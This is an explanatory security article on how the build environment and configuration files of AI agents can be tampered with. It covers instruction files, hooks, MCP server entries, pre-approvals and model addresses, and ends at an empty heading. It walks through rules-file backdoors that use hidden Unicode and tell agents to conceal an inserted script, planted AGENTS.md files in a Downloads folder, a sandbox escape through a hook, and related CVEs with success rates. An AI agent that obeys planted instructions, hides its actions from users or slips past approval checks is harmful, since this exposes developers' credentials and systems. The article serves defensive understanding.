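# Securing the build environment and configuration of AI agents

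## What determines how an agent behaves before it starts work?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. It might look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the same weights can serve both a bank and a furniture shop. The configuration turns them into a particular agent. It includes everything outside the weights that software loads to set the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and connections. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the main kinds of configuration file. They are system prompts (the operator's standing instructions, placed before any user's message), tool configuration, skills (installable folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task) and deployment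 settings.

Someone who can change an agent's build environment or configuration controls the agent from its first action without touching the model. For example, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) that an unauthorised edit to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it start talking about "white genocide" in South Africa.

### From source files to the first message

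For example, a furniture shop might have a customer-support agent that answers questions about products, processes returns and passes hard cases to a person. Its developers keep the system prompt, the code for each tool, a list of outside software packages and a settings file in a repository. The settings file is a structured file that the agent's software, rather than the model, reads and applies.

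A build service collects these pieces, downloads the packages and packs everything into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any machine. The machines, accounts and inputs used for this work make up the build environment. The finished image is stored in a registry until a hosting platform retrieves it. A hosting platform is a service that stores, builds or runs agents or their tools for many customers.

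According to AWS's *microVMs*, the documentation for Amazon's agent-hosting service, the platform records version 1 when the shop deploys its agent. Every later change to the image or the network settings creates a new version that nobody can alter afterwards. Customers' requests arrive at an endpoint, an address that points to one version. The default endpoint moves to the newest version automatically, so a team that wants a delay has to create its own endpoint and move it deliberately. The frozen versions preserve a record of what ran earlier, but they don't stop a bad update from reaching the next customer through the default endpoint.

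When a customer opens the chat window, the platform starts a small virtual machine for that session alone. It destroys the machine after fifteen idle minutes or after eight hours, whichever comes first. Inside the machine, the agent's software starts and reads its settings. It connects to any MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. It runs any hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. Then it assembles one long text from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any instruction files (text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent reads as guidance) and, last, the customer's question, "Where is my sofa?" It sends this text to the model's address.

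The first model call contains the customer's question, preceded by text that was in place before the customer typed. The model returns either text for the customer or a request to use a tool. The software checks a tool request against the permissions before running it.

AWS also offers a faster way to start agents. The platform initialises the agent once, takes a snapshot when the agent first reports a healthy status, and restores that snapshot for each new instance. Every new instance therefore contains whatever the agent loaded before the snapshot, wanted or unwanted.

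Some agents don't need an image. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a stored, versioned record containing a model, a system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a session created with only the agent's ID uses the latest version unless the developer pins an older one. OpenAI's hosted agents can take similar components in the request that creates the session. In each case, the configuration is loaded before the agent starts work.

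### A sample configuration

An invented configuration for the shop's agent might look like this:

```
system_prompt:  Answer questions about orders and returns.
                Never refund more than £100.
model_address:  model-gateway.internal
tools:          look_up_order, issue_refund
permissions:    look_up_order = allow
                issue_refund  = ask a person
hook:           at session start, run fetch_opening_hours
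```

| Line | What it controls | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's job and its refund limit | The model |
| Model address | Which server receives the conversation and writes the replies | The software |
| Tools | Which actions the agent can request | Both: the model reads the descriptions, the software runs the code |
| Permissions | Which requests run at once and which wait for a person | The software |
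| Hook | A program that runs before the first message | The software, though its output may reach the model |

The third column matters most. The £100 limit is only a request to the model because it sits in the system prompt, so a customer with a sad story might persuade the model to allow £150. Customers cannot get around the permission line this way, because software enforces it whatever the model decides. Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, also distinguishes between instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, and the software that controls what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration".

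Software enforcement also has limits. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow exception. A rule that denies a tool by name hides the tool from the model. A rule about particular shell commands is weaker because it matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that it may not catch the same program started another way. In Anthropic's hosted service, the standard toolset runs every request without asking unless the developer sets a different policy.

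A tool consists of a description that the model reads and code that runs, and an intruder can alter either. MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) gives the example of an email tool that sends the message as asked but silently adds a blind-copy recipient. In that case, the model follows no hostile instruction and may behave perfectly.

Hooks also bypass the model's judgement by design, and Anthropic's guide recommends them for actions that must always happen. Plain text that a session-start hook prints goes into the model's context, so an altered hook can both run a program and change what the model reads. The model address is possibly the most powerful line in the sample, because whoever runs the server at that address sees everything the agent sends and writes every reply, including the requests to use tools.

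### Three points of attack

An intruder can reach this configuration through its files, through the management console, or through the hosting platform or build environment.

Developers with access to the repository can normally write to an agent's configuration files, as can anyone whose proposed change a maintainer accepts. Programs running under a developer's account usually can too. Claude Code itself writes to them, saving a rule when a user gives a command standing approval. How many agents one change reaches depends on the file. Anthropic's settings guide describes a personal file that covers every project on one person's machine, and a project file that stays on one disk until somebody commits it, after which it reaches every teammate's copy. Anthropic says managed settings go to every developer's machine in an organisation and override nearly all other settings.

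The **management console** is the web page or programming interface through which people create, change and stop agents. Administrators can make changes through it, and so can any script that holds a suitable key. If new sessions use the latest version, one edit to the shop's agent affects every customer who opens a chat afterwards. If an organisation delivers its managed settings through Anthropic's console, one edit can reach every machine on which a member of staff has signed in. In June 2026, MITRE added an entry to ATLAS on stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. An intruder with an administrator's cookie can open an agent's control panel without a password, and may also get past multi-factor authentication because the administrator has already completed that step.

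Write access to the **hosting platform or build environment** belongs mostly to people and accounts outside the customer's organization: the platform's engineers, the accounts that run its automated systems, and, less directly, whoever writes the packages that the build downloads. A change at this level can affect every agent that the service builds or hosts, across otherwise unrelated customers. A customer's own repository can stay clean, so a developer who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

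### Tampering, prompt injection and altered weights

MITRE catalogued the technique *Modify AI Agent Configuration* in September 2025. Its definition begins, "Adversaries may modify the configuration files for AI agents on a system." Such changes outlast any single agent and affect all the agents that share the configuration. MITRE's examples include editing the system prompt, replacing the sources an agent draws its knowledge from, changing the settings of connected tools, and switching off controls that require a person's approval. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", the middle of its three levels. The highest level, "Realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

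The definition covers only files, but MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* also includes configuration dashboards, and the entry on cookies covers control panels. It makes sense to read the technique as covering files, dashboards and control panels, because the altered agent behaves the same way however the change was made.

Prompt injection is a different problem, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, someone places hostile instructions in content that an agent reads while working. MITRE's *Indirect*, the entry on injection through data, mentions text from databases and websites. For the shop, it could be a hidden line in a returns form. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* notes that the effects can last for a whole interactive session, which for the shop's agent means one customer's conversation.

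Configuration tampering differs from prompt injection more in authority than in duration. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the usual order of precedence as developer, operator, user, and then the environment, which includes web pages and tool output. Injection through environmental content works when a model treats that content as if it ranked near the top. Tampered configuration already carries the operator's authority, so a model that follows it is behaving as it was trained to. Progress against injection may therefore not help against tampering, and could even make it slightly worse, since a model that follows its system prompt more faithfully will also follow a forged one more faithfully. Training still provides some protection, because a model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction whatever its source. That protection doesn't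 cover the hook or the model address, which never pass through the model.

Chu proves a formal version of this point, that a defence that reads only one layer's data has no added chance of detecting an attack confined to another layer. The proof is short because Chu assumes that the layers share no data, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The assumption is reasonable enough for the shop, because a filter that scans customers' messages never opens the settings file.

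Altering a model's weights is the other attack closely related to changing an agent's configuration. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* covers changing a model's weights or architecture, and hiding malware that may run when a computer loads the model. The change lasts and affects every agent built on the model. But the intruder has to retrain or replace the model, which is very hard when a large provider holds the weights and the shop has only the model's address. Altered weights are also hard to detect, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. Configuration is mostly plain text and code, so a person who knows where to look can often see a change and restore the old version. However, configuration also includes the model's address, and an intruder who changes it can swap in a different model and get much the same result as altering the weights.

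MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes a related technique, in which an attacker prompts an agent to save instructions to its own memory. The change arrives through conversation, as in injection, but it lasts, as in tampering. The two are even harder to separate in Claude Code, which starts every session by loading notes that the model itself has written.

### Why a restart does not help

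If an intruder tampers with an agent's configuration, the agent loads those changes again when it restarts, so a restart doesn't fix the problem as it often does with other programs. Each Claude Code session begins with an empty context window, which is the text the model works from, and so does the shop's agent in its new virtual machine. This protects well against injection, because a customer's hostile message disappears with the session, but changes to the configuration remain. An intruder doesn't always have to wait for a restart, since Claude Code monitors its settings files and applies most edits to a session already under way.

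The agent is also badly placed to notice a tampered system prompt. It can at least weigh an instruction injected halfway through a conversation against the original instructions above it, but the system prompt is the first thing it reads, and nothing in the context shows that yesterday's refund limit was £100 and today's is £10,000. A monitor that learns normal behaviour from a new agent's first sessions has the same problem, because it will learn the tampered behaviour as normal. Any comparison has to be made outside the agent, against a stored version or a reviewed copy that the intruder could not also change.

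Researchers have given this kind of persistence fairly little attention. Chu classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm: within one model call, within one session, across sessions through memory, or through weights and training data. An altered settings file fits none of these well, because it persists across sessions without changing memory or weights. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers by four time spans, with some papers in more than one of the 28 cells. Only nine of the resulting 144 assignments were for the slower attacks on agent coordination, installed components and governance. One person did the sorting, and the search left out vendors' security advisories, where flaws in particular products tend to appear first. The count is a fair guide to academic interest but doesn't reliably show how often such attacks happen.

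### Who the attackers are

Four kinds of attacker matter for the configuration of a new agent. The first is an outside contributor, who has no account with the organization but can propose a change to a public repository or publish a package or skill that its developers might install. This attacker needs a person or an automated process to accept the change, package or skill. The second is someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials. This attacker doesn't need anyone to accept anything, because the console grants the thief the administrator's access, and the logs will record the thief's actions under the administrator's name.

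An insider already has legitimate access and knows which changes are reviewed carefully and which are approved with little scrutiny. A compromised supplier is a company or author further up the supply chain, such as a package maintainer, an MCP server operator or the hosting platform, and is often a victim too. Some suppliers are hostile from the start. MITRE describes attackers who publish a sound component, wait for people to adopt it and then send out a malicious update. This works because buyers examine a component most closely before they first install it.

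Someone in one of these roles can sometimes gain the access of another. A contributor whose code runs during a build may be able to steal the credentials stored there, which in practice makes them an administrator. Ordinary customers are not on the list because tricking the agent in conversation is prompt injection, a separate kind of attack. But if the agent has permission to write to its own configuration files, a customer can use a single successful injection to make a lasting change, as an outside contributor could, without anyone's approval.

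## How do altered instruction files change what an agent does?

An instruction file is the easiest part of an agent's configuration to tamper with, because it is ordinary prose with no required format and the agent loads it based on its name and folder. Suppose the furniture shop's developers use a coding agent to maintain the software behind their customer-support agent, and their repository contains an AGENTS.md file with lines such as "run the tests before every commit". Someone who adds a line to that file can influence every later change the coding agent makes, including changes to the refund tool.

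### How the file reaches the model

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads instruction files before it does any work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts with a machine-wide file in the user's Codex folder, then works down from the top of the repository to the folder where the session began, taking at most one file from each folder. It joins the texts in that order. Files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they come later in the combined text.

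Claude Code does much the same with CLAUDE.md files. *CLAUDE.md Examples (2026)*, a guide by the software vendor Morph, explains that Claude Code walks up the folder tree from the working folder, collects every such file and joins them from the top down. An organisation-wide file, which users can't exclude, comes first, followed by personal instructions and then project instructions. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where it finds no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. This means an AGENTS.md file planted for another company's agent can now reach Claude Code too.

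This order is awkward for defenders. A company might use its organisation-wide file to tell every agent to ask before installing a package. That file always loads, but a project file that loads after it can say installation is fine, and the model then has to resolve the conflict. A very long file near the top of a repository could also keep the files below it from loading, because Codex by default stops adding files once their total reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words of English.

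### Why the model usually obeys, but not always

An instruction file, unlike a settings file, only guides the model, making some actions more likely and others less likely. The model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of its reply, and the software normally picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same file and request can lead to different actions on two runs. Anthropic tells developers that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently.

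An agent is likely to follow an altered instruction file partly because of where the text appears. According to agentconfig-ing.pages.dev's *agents md*, an unofficial reference page, Codex presents each AGENTS.md file to the model as a message from the user. A model trained to do what its user asks will then treat a line in the file as a request from that user. Developers rely on this behavior to avoid repeating their instructions.

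### Text that reviewers cannot see

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) is an early demonstration of what an altered instruction file can do. Pillar Security, where Karliner works, named the attack "Rules File Backdoor". Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, call instruction files "rules files".

The visible part of Karliner's file asked for good practice in writing web pages, but the file also contained invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that join letters or change the direction of text but don't appear on screen. A model receives the characters themselves rather than a picture of the screen, so it can read a message that a human reviewer can't see. GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes didn't show the characters, so a maintainer could have read every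 visible word and approved the file in good faith.

The hidden message told the agent to add a script from an outside server to the pages it wrote. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* adds that the message described the script as company security policy and told the agent not to mention it. When the researchers asked for a web page, Cursor and Copilot both added the script without mentioning it in their replies. Karliner gave no success rate, so the demonstration did not establish how often the attack works.

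Cursor said on 6 March 2025 that users were responsible for managing the risk, and it kept to that position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub likewise replied that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it began to display a warning on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps reviewers who open the file on that site, but not developers who copy a rules file from a forum straight into an editor.

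### Where the 84% figure comes from

Hostile instructions don't need to be invisible if nobody reads the file closely. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025), which used plain wording throughout, is the source of the often-repeated claim that poisoned rules files succeed 84% of the time. The researchers took five rules files from a popular public collection and matched each with a real open-source project. In each test, they inserted one of 314 hostile instructions, which asked the agent to run a command of a kind that intruders use, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account. They then gave the agent an ordinary job, usually tidying up the code, and recorded every command it ran. They collected 2,826 results.

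When Cursor chose the model automatically, the hostile instruction succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The 84% is therefore the top of a range. On one of the five projects, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |

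Gemini was easier to hijack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot. Changing the editor shifted the hijacking rate by 17 to 36 percentage points, while switching between these two models shifted it by 8 to 11. A rate for either model is therefore of little use unless the editor is also specified.

The tests favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues switched on automatic approval in both editors, so no one could refuse a command. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the hostile command but didn't complete the attacker's instruction. In a sample they checked by hand, the agent fully carried out the instruction in 89.6% of the successful attacks. If that share holds for all the successful attacks, the 84% success rate falls to about 75%. They ran each test once, with models current in May 2025.

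A smaller experiment in the same study, using 20 of the hostile instructions, shows how much an attack's success depends on its wording. The attack still worked in at least 15 of the 20 cases each time the researchers varied the developer's request. When they varied the text around the hostile instruction, some versions worked as well as before, but two that gave the agent less reason to think the command was part of the job almost always failed, with one working in no cases and the other in one. A published success rate depends on the wording as much as on the model, and a real attacker can try several drafts and keep the best.

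### A planted file on a customer's machine

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security on 22 October 2026, begins with a real case in which the agent-monitoring product the company sells stopped a coding agent from installing a package already known to be malicious on a customer's computer. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

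Forever explains that a website can save a file to that folder without a click, choosing its name and contents. The firm built a page that does this. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. There is no evidence that the attacker used this route against this customer. The attack also requires somebody to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which about half of Forever's customers do, by the firm's own count.

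*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes a planted 13 KB file that read like dull engineering guidelines, with malicious instructions near the end. The instructions were to install a package and change Codex's machine-wide settings, so that every later Codex session on the computer would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. According to Markovic, the file's length and tone both helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

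Forever replayed the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the program that the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. As a safeguard, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to send the agent's model traffic through a server described as the company's internal gateway. They have never found such a file on a customer's machine. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a settings change and often refuses, and Markovic reports that the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex. It still made the change about half the time, which sent the user's login token to the researchers' server.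 KIberblick reports that getting code to run within the same session worked less often, about a fifth of the time. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, a news report, gives one half as the rate for running code, but Markovic quotes the researchers as giving that figure for the settings change.

The two agents received different files that asked for different things, so the gap between 90% and 50% is a poor measure of their relative security. KIberblick points out that nobody has checked the numbers independently and that the post also serves as advertising. Its account gives percentages without the number of trials, so "more than 90%" could describe a dozen runs or several hundred. A dozen would be enough to show that the file worked reliably against Codex, but not to tell 90% from 75%.

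Forever Security writes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from either company by 2 November. That leaves the remedies to users. KIberblick recommends starting agents only in the main folder of a known project, using an empty folder for quick jobs, and leaving approval prompts and isolation switched on. If an agent has already obeyed a planted file, deleting the file isn't enough, because the changed settings remain. The user also has to remove those settings and replace any login tokens.

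The vendors could do more than "nothing to patch" suggests, even without making the model better at spotting attacks. Codex already distinguishes between trusted and untrusted folders, so OpenAI could prevent the Downloads folder from ever becoming trusted. Either company could show the user any new or changed instruction file before an agent first follows it.

### Would better-trained models solve the problem?

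*OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) gives an example from July 2026 of an altered instruction file changing what an agent does. Waizman, a researcher at Backslash Security, added one line to a project's AGENTS.md file instructing Codex to copy a file of cloud passwords to another folder. When Waizman then asked for a simple greeting, Codex copied the file before saying hello. It was running in the mode meant for unattended work, in which it doesn't ask a person to approve each command. Current versions refuse that instruction. As models improve, the problem will probably fade for some requests. Waizman suspects that a disguised command or one split into several steps might still get through, but reports no test of either.

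The most encouraging results on newer models come from tests of prompt injection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) replayed 43 real attacks that people had hidden in text on GitHub against five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the models never carried out the hidden instruction, and a small, fast one did so about one time in five. Some of that resistance was a failure to respond, since Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. Attacks succeeded more often in other tests. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests agents by attacking them automatically, found that standard injection succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code.

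These results are hard to apply to instruction files because, unlike bug reports or web pages, such files are meant to direct the model. The model doesn't know who wrote each instruction, so it has to judge it by its content.

Suppose the shop's security team adds a line that tells coding agents to use the company's new package for handling refunds. An intruder who registered that package name before the company did adds the same line to another copy of the repository. The model reads the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to obey. Training can raise or lower that likelihood, but it can't make the model obey the team and refuse the intruder. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the text, such as a record of who changed the file or a check on who owns the package.

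Training a model to refuse certain instructions works against the crudest attacks, because intruders usually want things that owners don't. Honest instruction files hardly ever tell an agent to copy passwords, so a model that always refuses to do so loses very little. But attackers can choose requests that honest files also contain, such as routing traffic through an internal gateway or using particular packages.

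*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (October 2026) tested a request of this kind. The researchers added text to rules files that steered agents towards packages whose names the attacker had chosen, including one name close to that of a widely used mathematics library. They refined the text on one agent and then used it against four popular agents built on different software and different models. It succeeded in about 75% of cases on one measure and 65% on the other. When they kept the model the same and changed only the software around it, the success rates varied substantially, much as they had between Cursor and Copilot a year earlier.

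Other malicious files have almost no effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested files that told agents to leave security checks out of their code. The files covered 12 types of weakness. One version presented the omission as good engineering, and another simply demanded it. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. The study was small, and the paper calls for larger ones, but the result is a good reason not to apply the 84% to every kind of request. Agents seem to follow a planted instruction to do one specific thing more readily than a general instruction to write worse code.

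The same study found that some agents flagged the file as an attack but wrote vulnerable code anyway, so recognising an attack doesn't ensure that an agent will resist it. The agents also differed sharply in what they told the developer about the file's influence, so a developer can't assume the file was harmless just because the agent didn't mention it.

These numbers can't yet establish a trend over time because the studies used different files, software and definitions of success. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, using attacks planted in code repositories. Codex was the most vulnerable agent with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. The attacks worked best, and drew the fewest warnings, when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests. Liu and colleagues had found that the user's request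 made little difference, but they tested only 20 hostile instructions in one editor. A proper test of the optimistic view would run the same instruction files in the same software with several generations of models, including the newest.

Even a large improvement in agents' resistance to these attacks might not be enough, because an attack can succeed in any session that loads the altered instruction file. Suppose better training cuts the success rate to 5% per session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A team of ten developers could easily start that many sessions in a day. When an agent refuses the instructions, the file stays in place for the next session unless the agent reports it and somebody acts on the report.

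## How do altered settings files run code, remove approvals or redirect traffic?

The agent's software acts on an altered settings file directly, often before the model has received any input. If an intruder changes the hook in the furniture shop's configuration, the software runs the new command at the next session start. On a vulnerable version this works every time, however well trained the model is, whereas poisoned rules files depend on the model following them and had a success rate of 84%.

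For the same reason, vendors can fix these weaknesses more completely. A vendor can rewrite the software so that a hook never runs without approval, which protects everyone who updates. Deciding how much approval is enough is harder.

When a developer first opens a project folder, most coding agents ask only whether to trust it, and they load the project's settings if the developer says yes. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security firm Check Point, that reviewers tend to treat the settings files a team shares through its repository as background information and check them less carefully than code.

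### Hooks

*Hooks*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, suggests using hooks to log conversations and scan prompts for API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to a service. Other teams use hooks to tidy code after each edit or block changes to production files.

Someone who controls a hook can run any program with the user's access. Hooks can also do much of what the other settings do. A Codex hook can approve a request, and if no other hook denies it, the user never sees the prompt. *Gemini CLI hooks*, the documentation for Google's coding agent, describes hooks that run before each model request and can rewrite the prompt, swap the model or supply an invented reply. An intruder can also do harm by deleting a hook. If the shop relies on one to block edits to the refund tool, deleting it lets those edits through without visibly breaking anything.

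Donenfeld and Vanunu tested Claude Code in July 2025 with a project whose hook opened the calculator. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder and mentioned running files "with your permission". They chose yes, expecting to be asked again before anything ran, but the calculator opened at once. Anthropic described the fault as an unclear warning in its advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, and fixed it by rewriting the warning. A hook could still run after one yes, but users now had a better idea of what they were agreeing to.

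Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that planted session-start hooks in Claude Code projects. The hooks ran each time someone reopened an affected project. The Miasma worm, a self-replicating program, also used hooks.

An attacker can also use a hook to escape a sandbox, the restricted area in which an agent runs commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that allowed this. The sandbox failed to protect one of the project's settings files if that file didn't exist when the session began. Hostile code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

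The best defence so far is to require approval for each hook and require it again if the hook changes. Codex detects changes by computing a digest, or short fingerprint, of each hook's definition, and it skips any new or altered hook until the user has reviewed it. According to Datadog Security Labs, this began with version 0.129.0, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Gemini CLI likewise treats a hook as new and untrusted if its name or command changes. In August 2026 Claude Code had no equivalent check.

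The Codex digest covers the hook's definition but not the files it refers to. An intruder could leave the shop's hook line unchanged and rewrite the `fetch_opening_hours` program it starts, and the digest would still match. Administrators can set Codex to ignore every hook except those the organisation manages, but they then have to protect the managed scripts as well.

### MCP server entries

Teams keep MCP server entries in the repository so that each new developer gets the same tools, such as access to a database or GitHub, without any setup. The agent's software connects to remote servers over the network, but it starts local servers on the developer's own machine, so the entry for a local server contains the command to start it.

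Whoever controls the settings entry chooses which program runs. The program starts with the session, even if the model never uses its tools. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the AI security company Adversa AI, points out that in Claude Code such a program runs outside any sandbox with the developer's full access, so it can read login keys and the source code of unrelated projects.

A flaw of this kind in Claude Code is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in a public catalogue of flaws. After the hook report, Anthropic had added a warning that a project's MCP entries could run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu then found that a project could turn on two settings that approve MCP servers automatically, which teams use to avoid repeated questions. In their test, the program started before the user had answered the trust question. They reported this on 3 September 2025, and by 22 September Anthropic had changed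 Claude Code so that no server could start before the user approved, whatever the project's settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the official record, attributes the flaw to a bug in the startup trust dialog.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-12957. In *MCP Auto-Execution*, Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, describes two faults that made each other worse. Amazon Q started any server listed in a project's configuration and passed that server everything in the developer's environment, usually including live cloud credentials. In Wiz's test, a single file in a copied repository was enough to capture details of the developer's active AWS session.

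AWS and Wiz disagree about whether users had to consent before the servers started. AWS's official bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), states that the user must first trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz reports that there was no prompt and that nothing stopped the servers from starting in untrusted folders. The Hacker News (2026) gives a milder account, that Amazon Q did not ask separately about the servers. This would reconcile the two, except that Wiz also wrote that there was no workspace trust check. Since the fix, which Amazon released 22 days after Wiz's report, Amazon Q warns about an untrusted server and lets the developer inspect and reject its command.

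An approval prompt that shows the command lets a careful person judge it. Wiz also recommends starting each server with as little of the developer's environment as possible, which limits the damage when someone approves the wrong server. The shop's order-lookup server needs access to orders but not the keys to the company's cloud account.

### Pre-approved actions

Developers pre-approve some actions because an agent that requests permission before every test run is tiresome to use. The shop might let its coding agent run tests freely but require a person's approval for refunds. If an intruder changes the `issue_refund` setting from "ask a person" to "allow", the agent can issue refunds without that approval.

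This change depends on the model more than a hook does, because the model still has to request the refund. The model may do so on its own or because a customer persuaded it, and the altered setting removes the person who would have refused. An intruder who can also edit the instruction file can use that edit to prompt the action and the altered setting to hide it.

Claude Code accepts lists of pre-approved actions from project settings and, according to Adversa AI, shows no special warning. But if a project asks for the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, a red warning appears with "No, exit" as the default answer. Anthropic strengthened this protection after CVE-2026-33068, a flaw fixed in version 2.1.53 that let the same project setting skip the trust question. Adversa AI finds the contrast odd because a project's MCP entries, which can start any program without any action by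 the model, get no red warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

Codex has a sandbox and a separate approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox as limiting what Codex can technically do when it runs model-generated commands, and the approval policy as determining when it must ask first. If the approval step is removed, the sandbox still limits the damage, because an unapproved command can't reach a blocked network. But *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security company Mindgard, lists both among the settings that a trusted project's configuration can influence. An intruder who can edit that configuration file may therefore be able to weaken both protections.

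Adversa AI argues that pre-approvals do not belong in a shared repository and that developers should keep them in their personal settings. That goes a little far, since project settings exist so that teams can share a setup, but the advice does suit any entry that permits more than a harmless routine action. An organisation can also set the list of pre-approvals centrally, where a project cannot override it, and use deny rules for the actions that matter most.

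### The model address

A company may send its agents' model requests through its own gateway, perhaps to record them or control spending, so the address that receives the requests has to be adjustable. Whoever changes that address gains control of the conversation and the credential for the paid model account.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found CVE-2026-21852 partly by accident. To study Claude Code's traffic, they had used a value in the project's settings file to redirect it to their own server. Requests began to arrive before they had answered the prompt asking whether they trusted the project. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages from the repository, and each included the full API key in plaintext. A developer who opened a hostile project would therefore lose the key even if they then declined to trust it.

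The loss could extend to colleagues, because Anthropic lets teams group their API keys into workspaces with shared file storage. With one key, the researchers could add and delete files, and get around a rule against downloading files that others had uploaded. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives a severity of only 5.3, with low ratings for the effect on confidentiality. That score seems low for a team that keeps customer records in a shared workspace, but about right for a single developer with a spending cap.

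Accounts of the fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now sends no requests until the user has confirmed trust. Adversa AI lists the setting as blocked for projects altogether. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), describes only the requests sent before the trust prompt, which fits Donenfeld and Vanunu's account better. If they are right, a project can still redirect traffic once somebody trusts it. A cautious team should assume it can, lock the address centrally and replace any key that may have gone to the wrong server.

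The table gives severities on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The score for the hook flaw comes from Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, the score for CVE-2025-59536 from *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, and the score for Amazon Q from The Hacker News.

| Flaw | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | 8.7 | Before 1.0.87 | Clearer warning |
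| Claude Code MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 8.7 | Before 1.0.111 | No server starts before approval |
| Claude Code model address (CVE-2026-21852) | 5.3 | Before 2.0.65 | No requests before the user confirms trust |
| Amazon Q MCP servers (CVE-2026-12957) | 8.5 | Language server before 1.65.0 | A prompt for untrusted servers |

The Amazon flaw was in the language server that Amazon Q uses in four code editors. AWS advises customers to install version 1.69.0, which also fixes a second flaw that could let a project reach files outside its own folder. The official records for the three CVEs list no known exploitation, but the assessments for the two Claude Code flaws date from the day of publication, so they don't account for any later exploitation.

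### Should one approval cover later changes?

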